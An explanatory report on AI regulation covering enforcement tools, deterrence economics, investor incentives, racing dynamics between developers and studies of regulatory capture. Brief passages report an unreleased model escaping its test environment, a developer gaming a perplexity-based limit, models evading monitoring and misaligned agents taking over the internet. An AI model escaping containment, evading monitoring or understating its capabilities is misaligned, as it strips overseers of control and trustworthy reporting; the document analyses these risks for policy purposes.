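# Why AI developers and their investors may resist regulation, and how accountability for AI deployment could be enforced

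## Binding rules for AI and the ways to enforce them

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through binding rules and voluntary commitments. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public body or a court can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a promise, and a company that breaks one may lose goodwill but usually has no legal liability unless it has broken a law against deceiving consumers. Much AI policy is not binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the relevant provisions in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most capable models. Only 22 percent of those provisions were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, codes of practice, national strategies and proposals.

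The same distinction appears in the US debate over federal legislation. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, because voluntary agreements cover only what the companies agree to. Companies and their investors can contest such rules both when legislators write them and when someone tries to enforce them.

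### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Laws need a more precise definition. California's SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

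These companies depend on chip designers such as Nvidia and on cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which sell them computing power and in some cases own part of them. Venture funds and founders hold large stakes, whose value depends on how quickly and freely the developer can sell its products. Deployers are businesses that use another company's model, such as a bank that runs its customer service on a model it rents. The law can place a duty on one of these parties when another holds the information needed to meet it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, found this problem in the EU's AI Act, which requires the builders of some AI systems to make human oversight possible but does not require model developers to give them enough detail to do it well.

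The public enforcers are regulators, state attorneys general and courts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In the EU, a central AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI products. Each US state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. Courts decide whether a company broke the law, and many US penalties need a judge's order.

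### Four kinds of rule

A disclosure duty requires a company to give certain information to the government or the public. SB 53, for instance, makes large frontier developers publish a description of how they manage catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, John Bailey argues that transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The weakness of a disclosure duty is that a company can fully disclose a danger without having to remove it.

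Safety duties govern the product or the way a company makes it. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used to decide access to education, will have to design them so that a person can oversee and stop them.

A law can bar companies from releasing an AI model until an authority approves it. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require such approval for advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) observe in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, mostly leaves providers to assess their own compliance.

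Under liability rules, a company is free to act but must pay for injuries that follow. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Real statutes mix these types. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that departs from its own published framework. This makes the disclosure close to a safety duty, though the company itself decides what that duty requires.

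### Acting before harm and acting after it

Disclosure, safety and permission rules apply before anyone is hurt (*ex ante*), while liability applies afterwards (*ex post*). In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the classic analysis of the choice between them, the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four deciding factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

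The first consideration often favours liability. A company that understands its product better than any official can pick the cheapest effective precaution, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to. The next two favour regulation. A company does not bear the full cost of an accident if it is judgment-proof, meaning that the harm it causes exceeds what it owns, or if its victims never work out whom to sue. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), showed that neither method alone brings risk down to the right level and that using both is generally better.

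Writers on AI divide along similar lines. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues for more attention to remedies, because checks before release cannot reliably foresee harms that emerge only in use. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reviews a proposal to require certification before deployment in high-stakes uses, where violations are hard to detect and legal immunities limit redress. The two approaches suit different harms. A developer can compensate an injured user, but there may be no company left that could pay after an event well beyond the size SB 53 uses to define catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property destroyed).

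### The tools of enforcement

Investigations usually begin with a demand for information. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. The FTC's consumer-protection staff use a similar order, the civil investigative demand, which can also require a company to write reports and answer questions. The agency need not prove a violation first. According to the FTC (2025), the company may ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the commission has to ask a federal court to compel it. Defying the court is contempt. At this stage the company loses secrecy and staff time, though the documents may do it more harm later. State attorneys general have comparable powers. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety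 of its users, and that the company promised to respond constructively. Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) put the coalition at 42 attorneys general.

Civil penalties are payments to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. Each statute sets who may seek them and the maximum amount. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for one, for up to $1 million per violation. A company that deceives consumers for the first time generally owes the FTC no civil penalty. The commission must usually show that the company violated an existing order, or broke a specific rule when it knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful. A federal court then decides on the penalty. The EU's AI authorities can impose fines themselves.

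An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop. The FTC can ask for one when it has "reason to believe" that a company is violating the law or is about to, so a court can act before harm occurs. A judge decides whether the evidence justifies a temporary order and, later, a permanent one. Private plaintiffs can also ask for injunctions. An injunction can block a product feature or an entire launch.

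Many cases could instead end in a settlement. In an FTC consent order, the company accepts a set of obligations and gives up its right to judicial review without admitting liability, and the agency does not have to prove its case. The commission opens the order to public comment for thirty days before deciding whether to make it final. Once the order is final, each violation of it exposes the company to a civil penalty, which the company did not face for the first offence.

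Some FTC settlements have gone further and required companies to delete data together with the models they built from it, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the photo-app company Everalbum had ninety days to destroy every model and algorithm it had built, even partly, from unlawfully obtained user data. The company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so. Settlements followed with WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, with Edmodo, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The privacy group EPIC reasons that a business should not keep profiting from a model it built or improved by wrongdoing. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law paper, distinguishes orders based on how a company got its data from those based on how it used the model, and treats Rite Aid as an expansion of the remedy. A frontier developer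 forced to delete a model would lose the training run as well as the product, which would hurt it far more than a $1 million penalty.

If a company needs a permit, the agency that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. The statute sets the grounds, commonly that the company broke a permit condition or operated unsafely, and the agency can often act without going to court first. The company then loses revenue from the permitted activity during the dispute, which gives it a reason to settle quickly. California licenses driverless cars this way.

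An outside audit is a check by a body that is not part of the company. A statute, a regulator or a consent order can require one, or the company can promise one itself. An audit can start without proof of a violation, and the company loses some control over the evidence about its own systems. An audit carries no penalty unless another rule attaches one to its findings. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The coalition behind the letter to the Senate wants audits to be mandatory and independent.

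Private lawsuits let people who were hurt enforce the law themselves. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the injury. A product liability claim requires a defect or a missing warning. American civil cases are usually decided by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. A company that loses pays damages, and even one that wins may have had to hand over internal records. With AI, the hard part is proving causation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. Some statutes also rule out private lawsuits. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives individuals no right to sue under it, though other EU law may.

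Executives can be personally liable too. A regulator or plaintiff generally has to show that the executive took part in the conduct at issue, directed it or failed to take reasonable steps against it. The developed example is British financial regulation, where breaches of the conduct rules for senior managers must be reported to the Financial Conduct Authority, which can penalise the manager, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Florida's June 2026 lawsuit names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants, according to Today.Az's *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general* (2026).

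Public prosecutors bring criminal charges and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious offences, knowledge or intent. A convicted company faces fines and may lose licences or government contracts, and an individual can go to prison. The high standard of proof makes criminal charges poorly suited to careless design, but better suited to lying to investigators or destroying evidence.

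Whistleblower protection is a way to get information from inside AI companies. SB 53 covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but not to the press. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. If it fails, a court can order it to pay the employee's legal fees.

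### From detection to compliance

For any of these tools to work, someone must learn of the conduct, a rule must cover it, an authority must have jurisdiction and staff, a sanction must follow, and the company must obey or pay. A failure at any step can leave the company unaffected.

Authorities learn of violations from companies' own reports, from outsiders such as whistleblowers and complainants, and from their own investigations. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours when it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This reporting relies on the developer to notice the incident and classify it honestly.

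It can be unclear which rules apply to a particular use of AI. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40 percent of which could not be conclusively placed in one of the EU's risk categories. A company whose use of AI is hard to classify can argue in good faith that the strictest duties do not apply to it.

Many governments lack jurisdiction, or the legal authority to act, over AI developers based abroad. Those that have it still need staff who understand the technology. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the EU's AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 for similar experts in the European offices of leading AI companies.

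Even when an authority finds a problem, sanctions may not follow. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost no body that evaluates AI had the power to act on its findings. Regulators' own guidance can also weaken seemingly absolute rules that require a certain outcome. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed the guidance need only fix the failure for the future, which in practice reduces the duty to something like due diligence.

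The last step in enforcement is getting the company to comply. A company with no assets within a court's reach can ignore a fine, and one with too few assets can pay only part of what it owes. If the order is to change conduct or delete a model, somebody also has to check that the company has obeyed. Paravision itself reported that it had destroyed its models, and an agency that wants more than a company's own report needs its own inspectors, auditors or insiders.

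## Why developers and investors may gain from resisting rules

A company has a financial reason to resist a rule when obeying it would cost more than the company expects to lose from the harm the rule prevents. The company's loss can be much smaller than the total harm, because much of the damage from an AI accident could fall on people other than the company, its investors and its customers. Economists call this external harm. An example with invented numbers shows how it affects the decision to launch a product, and how large a sanction must be to change that decision.

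### The decision to launch

Suppose a developer can release a model now or test it for several more months. Releasing it now earns an extra $200 million but carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $50 billion of harm to others, a risk the tests would remove. The expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) is $500 million, $300 million more than the developer gains.

If the only sanction is a $1 million penalty for skipping the tests, and the authorities impose it half the time, the expected penalty is $500,000. The developer still expects to gain $199.5 million, so it launches. If it had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would expect to lose $300 million by launching, so it would wait.

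The economist Gary Becker worked out the general rule in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If a company has probability *p* of having to pay a penalty *F*, its expected penalty is *p* × *F*. Setting this equal to the harm, *H*, gives *F* = *H*/*p*. A developer that has to pay for only half of its accidents should owe $100 billion when it is held liable for a $50 billion accident.

The rule also gives the right penalty for skipping the tests, whether or not an accident follows. The expected harm is $500 million and the chance of paying is one half, so the penalty should be $1 billion, a thousand times the penalty in the example. Any penalty above $400 million would deter this developer.

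Becker also pointed out that catching offenders costs the state money, while raising a fine costs it very little. A government short of inspectors could therefore rely on high fines instead, but this works only if offenders can pay them.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Suppose the law makes the developer liable for all harm, but a court can seize only $10 billion of its assets. A $50 billion accident then costs the developer only $10 billion, so its expected payment falls from $500 million to $100 million. Early release earns $200 million, so the developer again chooses to launch early. In this example, any developer with less than $20 billion in seizable assets would do the same. Becker's rule recommends doubling the damages when the company escapes liability half the time, but this has no effect on a developer that could not pay the original sum.

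*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such judgment-proof companies take too little care and engage too readily in dangerous activities. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay.

A law can require insurance instead. If the developer had to insure the full $50 billion before release, a premium covering only the insurer's expected loss would be $500 million, and the developer would wait. If it found precautions that cut the risk to 0.1 percent, the premium would fall to $50 million and the release would become profitable, provided the precautions cost less than the remaining $150 million. This works only if the insurer has enough capital and can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If the insurer can't tell them apart, both pay the same premium, and taking precautions no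 longer lowers it.

Rules that apply before harm occurs also avoid the problem. The developer with $10 billion can afford a $1 billion penalty for skipping tests, even though it could never pay for the accident. An injunction or a refused permit works even against a company with no money.

The largest developers are richer than the one in the example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document that Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public, reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for a $50 billion accident. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic has also told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic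 or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Liability can't compensate anyone after human extinction, so only prevention is useful against the worst risks.

### What investors stand to lose

Investors have their own reasons to oppose a rule. For example, a hypothetical stake in a developer might have a 20 percent chance of becoming worth $10 billion and otherwise be worthless, giving it an expected value of $2 billion. If a new rule lowers the chance of success to 18 percent, the expected value falls to $1.8 billion. The investor has lost $200 million in expected value before the developer has paid any fines, and would rationally spend a good deal to stop the rule.

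Limited liability gives investors less reason to care about the harm a rule prevents. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but victims normally cannot pursue them for the rest. Suppose an investor has a $2 billion stake in a developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 billion accident, which would bankrupt the developer and wipe out the stake. Removing that risk is worth 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million, to the investor. A rule that removed it entirely but cost the investor $200 million would leave the investor $180 million worse off, while sparing the public $500 million of expected harm.

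This reasoning applies to a venture fund or a founder with most of their wealth in one company. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy would bear some of the external harm through its other holdings, so it has more reason to want the rule. Lenders such as bondholders receive fixed payments however well the company does, so they gain little from a gamble that might multiply the share price, but a rule that delays revenue could still threaten their repayment.

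Parekh (2026), in *AI*, valued Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion each in November. He put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, against annualised revenue of $81 billion and about $70 billion. Each company has therefore committed to spend roughly eleven times its current annual revenue. As with debt, a company must usually honour these commitments even if its sales don't grow as planned. If a rule delayed a tenth of Anthropic's revenue by three months, about $2 billion would arrive late, while the company's payments for computing power would still be due.

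Conventional borrowing seems to matter less at Anthropic. Mowshowitz traces the company's reported loss of about $80 billion to notes that rose in accounting value with the share price and have in effect already become shares. Cash flow in the first half of 2026 was a positive $3.9 billion. Outside shareholders will also have limited power to push for faster releases, because a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

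Anthropic's IPO filing gives some evidence of how the company sees regulation. US law requires a company selling shares to disclose the main risks to its investors, and lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so a warning is weak evidence that managers expect the event. In one unusual warning, however, Anthropic tells investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The risk is that officials might punish the company for asking for caution, which is different from the ordinary cost of complying with a safety rule.

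Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticised the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else. The imbalance exists partly because the filing is meant to protect people who buy shares. As a result, the most detailed disclosure a developer makes may largely leave out external harm.

### Why a company may ask for a rule

If the company has a competitor, it may want a rule that it would never follow alone. In the table below, two companies each choose whether to slow down for safety or to race. The payoffs are invented profits in millions of dollars, minus each company's own expected losses from accidents.

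| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A: 200, B: 200 | A: 0, B: 300 |
| **A races** | A: 300, B: 0 | A: 100, B: 100 |

Developer A earns more by racing whether developer B slows down (300 against 200) or races (100 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and earn 100 each, although each would have earned 200 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

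Company A will fight a rule that binds only itself, because it would be left with nothing, but it may campaign for a rule that binds both companies, because its profit would double. To stop them racing, that rule must carry an expected penalty of more than $100 million, because each company gains $100 million by racing, whatever the other does. A promise to slow down, or a $1 million penalty imposed half the time, would leave both companies racing.

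Whether both companies want a rule that slows them down depends on how much racing hurts the companies themselves. If almost all the harm fell on outsiders, each company might earn 250 if both raced and only 200 if both slowed down, so neither would want the rule. A company well ahead of its rival may also want a slowdown because it preserves the lead, while the rival objects for the same reason. Companies that agree to slow down might benefit at their customers' expense, as a cartel does. US antitrust law restricts such agreements for that reason, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

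Anthropic's public position matches the table fairly well. Amodei, its chief executive, writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he proposes three steps. Anthropic has committed on its own to the first, giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The second, limits on the rate of AI progress, needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs agreement with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz likewise reads the share-offering document to mean that Anthropic will host the evaluators but will slow down only if the industry does. He also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation with speed limits on that same process, to prevent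 AI from improving itself with no human in the loop. A company that believed it was in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely pursue this plan while asking for legal limits on it.

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 fits the table less well, since a company in the table would not slow down alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it. But such an escape makes racing less attractive to the company itself, since it damages its reputation and may bring lawsuits. The pause was also limited. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model about two weeks after Heath's article, and by mid-September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue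 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI makes the same argument as the table, that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. It says that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

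The proposal does not specify a first limit, an inspector or a sanction, so as it stands it would be a voluntary commitment, and a company that broke it would still collect the 300. OpenAI has asked for more elsewhere. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards, and in a policy statement OpenAI called for standards on when development should slow or stop. Neither request specifies who would enforce those standards.

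OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

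Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's loss figures, but objected to using loss as the only basis for a limit. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

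Kaplan also thinks that a developer could evade the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model, giving up almost nothing. A limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. He would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) came to a similar view from outside the companies in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They thought the limit was worth having, though weaker than other ways to slow development, and noted that a developer could game it.

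The two companies thus agree on the aim but disagree over the measure. This is roughly what we would expect from the table, but it does not show that either would accept a binding rule. A company can support limits in general and still dispute each specific measure, and its objections may be technically sound every time, as Kaplan's seem to be.

### Concentrated interests and the capture of rules

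Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why even a rule that would greatly benefit the public can fail politically. In an invented example, a rule would cost five companies $200 million each and bring 300 million people a benefit of $5 each. The public would gain $1.5 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. Each company can justify hiring lobbyists, lawyers and economists to fight the rule. Few people would spend a weekend reading a bill for $5, especially when they would get the money anyway if others did the work. The smaller group therefore tends to be better organised, although it has less at stake in total.

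If Olson is right, an industry will often win. George Stigler considered what it will ask for in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. The state can offer an industry subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors and help in keeping prices up, and the industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. On this view, an established company would oppose rules that only add to its costs and support rules that cost its rivals more. A compliance programme costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's current revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

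Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added an explanation of how such rules win public support, using the example of laws that ban alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists made the public, moral case for the ban, and bootleggers profited because it closed the legal shops for a day. In AI policy, safety campaigners might unknowingly make the public case for a costly licence that large developers would welcome. Equally, people who sincerely fear government overreach can supply arguments to companies that simply want lower costs. A company's warning about regulatory capture therefore deserves as much suspicion of self-interest as a company's request for regulation.

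In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applied this suspicion to Amodei's first essay. He agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A lead gives Anthropic a reason to favour a slowdown, but it also means that Anthropic would give up more than a weaker company if it slowed down alone, so one cannot infer its motive from its position in the race.

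### The case against new rules

Opponents of AI regulation have substantial arguments, and several of them come from people outside the companies.

Some complaints concern the number of lawmakers. A developer usually serves the same model to customers in every US state, so fifty legislatures can each write rules for one product. Some rules merely overlap, as when two states want similar reports on different forms, which costs money but is manageable. Others could contradict each other, for instance if one state required a company to keep users' conversations for investigators and another required it to delete them. Because building a separate model for one state is expensive, the strictest state's design rule may also become the national rule in practice, though voters elsewhere had no say in it. A single federal standard would address these complaints. Blocking state laws without replacing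 them would too, but it would also remove the protection those laws provide.

Regulators also make mistakes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that no agency can gather the detailed and changing information it would need to write good rules for a technology like AI, so officials end up guessing how it will develop. Once written, the rules are hard to change because US agencies must follow slow procedures that invite legal challenges. He places AI among inventions, from the printing press to comic books and video games, that first inspired wonder and then fear and legislation. He would rely instead on general law, under which fraud and negligence are already illegal whatever tool a person uses.

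Rules have recently fallen behind the technology. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many legal thresholds for AI models were written before models were trained to reason at length, and would have missed those models even though they were plainly among the most capable. The same thresholds can later cover too much, since in a few years a small company may be able to afford computing power that only the largest companies can afford today, but might not be able to afford compliance. Both Ball and Dickinson fear that detailed rules will favour the large developers they were meant to restrain.

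Regulatory delay also harms people. Amodei, who supports regulation, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If an AI-designed treatment would save 1,000 lives a month, a three-month review that finds nothing wrong leads to 3,000 preventable deaths. Regulators may give such deaths too little weight because the public can identify the people harmed by a product an agency approved, but not the people who would have lived if the agency had approved a different product sooner.

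The launch example left these benefits out. Suppose customers would gain $400 million from the early release beyond what they pay for it. Together with the developer's $200 million, that makes a total benefit of $600 million, which exceeds the expected harm of $500 million, so the release is worthwhile. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm and collected only its own $200 million would still wait, so full liability can block useful products.

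The answer also depends heavily on the 1 percent probability. At 0.1 percent, the expected harm is only $50 million, and the release is worthwhile even without counting the customers' gain. Nobody can measure the probability of a new kind of accident well, and informed people's estimates differ enormously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Someone who believes this will accept long delays that seem indefensible to someone who thinks the risk is negligible.

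Competition with China creates the same prisoner's dilemma between countries that exists between companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer in September that America cannot pause because China will not. Amodei also rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This argument is strongest against rules that would stop American development altogether. It is weaker against rules that cause little delay, such as incident reporting, or that protect models from theft. The dilemma is also a reason to seek an agreement that binds both countries. Amodei cites White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that some cooperation is possible, though verifying a slowdown would be far harder.

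Opponents of regulation disagree on what should replace it. Dickinson relies heavily on the courts, but liability works poorly when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. Ball would let developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. A developer that met their standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This would reduce the expected cost of an accident to the company, so its incentive to take care would depend more on how strict the private body was. Ball recognises that these bodies might compete by being lenient, and includes safeguards against this.

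### Sincere objections and self-interest

An objection can be correct even when the company raising it stands to profit. Motive matters most when outsiders cannot check the claim, such as when a developer says that a test is technically impossible or that a rule would force it to withdraw a product.

The alternative a company proposes helps show why it opposes a rule. If a developer objects to conflicting state laws, it should be willing to support a federal standard that is about as strict. If it thinks a threshold is badly drawn, it should be able to propose a better one that still covers its own models. A company that opposes every version of a rule, each time for a different reason, probably objects to the cost. A company's private lobbying should also match its public statements. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, whom Curi and colleagues quote, says that technology companies have a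 long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. Lobbying records, leaked drafts and testimony can show whether an AI company is doing this.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its sincerity than essays. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the company's perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer view of its position. OpenAI gave up a real advantage by doing this, though a small one beside the revenue at stake in a slowdown. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders would need the dates and amounts to judge how strong this evidence is. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September rather than contribute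 to what he saw as a reckless race, which is good evidence of his own sincerity but not of the company's.

It also helps to know what people believed before they had money at stake. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argued against a central regulator when he was a think-tank researcher, so he did not invent the argument to suit his employer. OpenAI may still have its own reasons for favoring it.

Once a law is in force, outsiders can check its opponents' forecasts. If a company predicted it would have to withdraw a product, and then complied without doing so, its prediction was either a mistake or a bargaining tactic. A single wrong forecast proves little, since honest people sometimes overestimate the cost of a new law and sometimes underestimate it. But if a company repeatedly overestimates the cost and never underestimates it, honest error is unlikely to be the explanation.

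## How AI companies influence rules: what three studies measured

Companies have reasons to shape AI rules. To find out whether they succeed, researchers have examined interviews with experts, news reports and the written comments that US agencies receive.

### Access, influence and capture

A company has access when it can put its case to the people who make a rule, and influence when they decide differently as a result. Regulatory capture is influence that leads to a rule, or the absence of one, that serves the industry at the public's expense.

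Suppose a lobbyist meets an official who is drafting a rule on reporting AI incidents. The meeting gives the lobbyist access, and if the official then extends the reporting deadline from three days to thirty because of what the lobbyist said, the lobbyist has influenced the rule. That influence is capture only if it leaves the public worse off. If a three-day deadline would have produced hasty, useless reports, the lobbyist has improved the rule. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture in much this way in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and stress that officials need some of what companies know.

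Access is the easiest of the three to count. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that industry employed 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Counting lobbyists doesn't show whether a rule changed. Capture is the hardest to establish because people first have to agree on what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

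### The channels that experts suspect

Wei and colleagues held those interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy, could add to it, and said which mattered most in AI at the time.

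| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems officials discuss, for instance by warning that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Argue their case in private meetings, at dinners or through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund university research or supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their systems, or publicise only the favourable ones |
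| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' regard for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored articles or host events with news organisations |

The numbers measure how many interviews treated a channel as important. They do not measure whether agenda-setting changes more rules than advocacy does, or whether either changes any. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewees were reacting to a list the researchers gave them. The study is best read as a preliminary guide to which channels to investigate.

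Most of the interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. The interviewees' main worry was weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors, the outcome George Stigler emphasised in his theory. One of the three doubted that AI companies had this aim, because the companies had not yet turned their models into a successful business. That reason no longer applies, given what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn.

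### Patterns in news coverage

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, went on to count examples. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and from these meetings and earlier research the team built a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- *Direct influence on policy* covers lobbying, private meetings, political donations and economic threats against governments.
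- *Conflicting involvement* covers officials who move between government and the industry, or who own part of a company they oversee.
- *Market influence* covers large companies that set technical standards without outsiders, or that enlist small businesses to oppose a rule.
- *Elusion of law* covers companies that ignore or misread existing law, move to places with weaker rules, or retaliate against whistleblowers.
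- *Epistemic and discourse influence* concerns what people believe. Companies fund research, exaggerate what AI can do and play down its harms, and governments repeat the industry's arguments.

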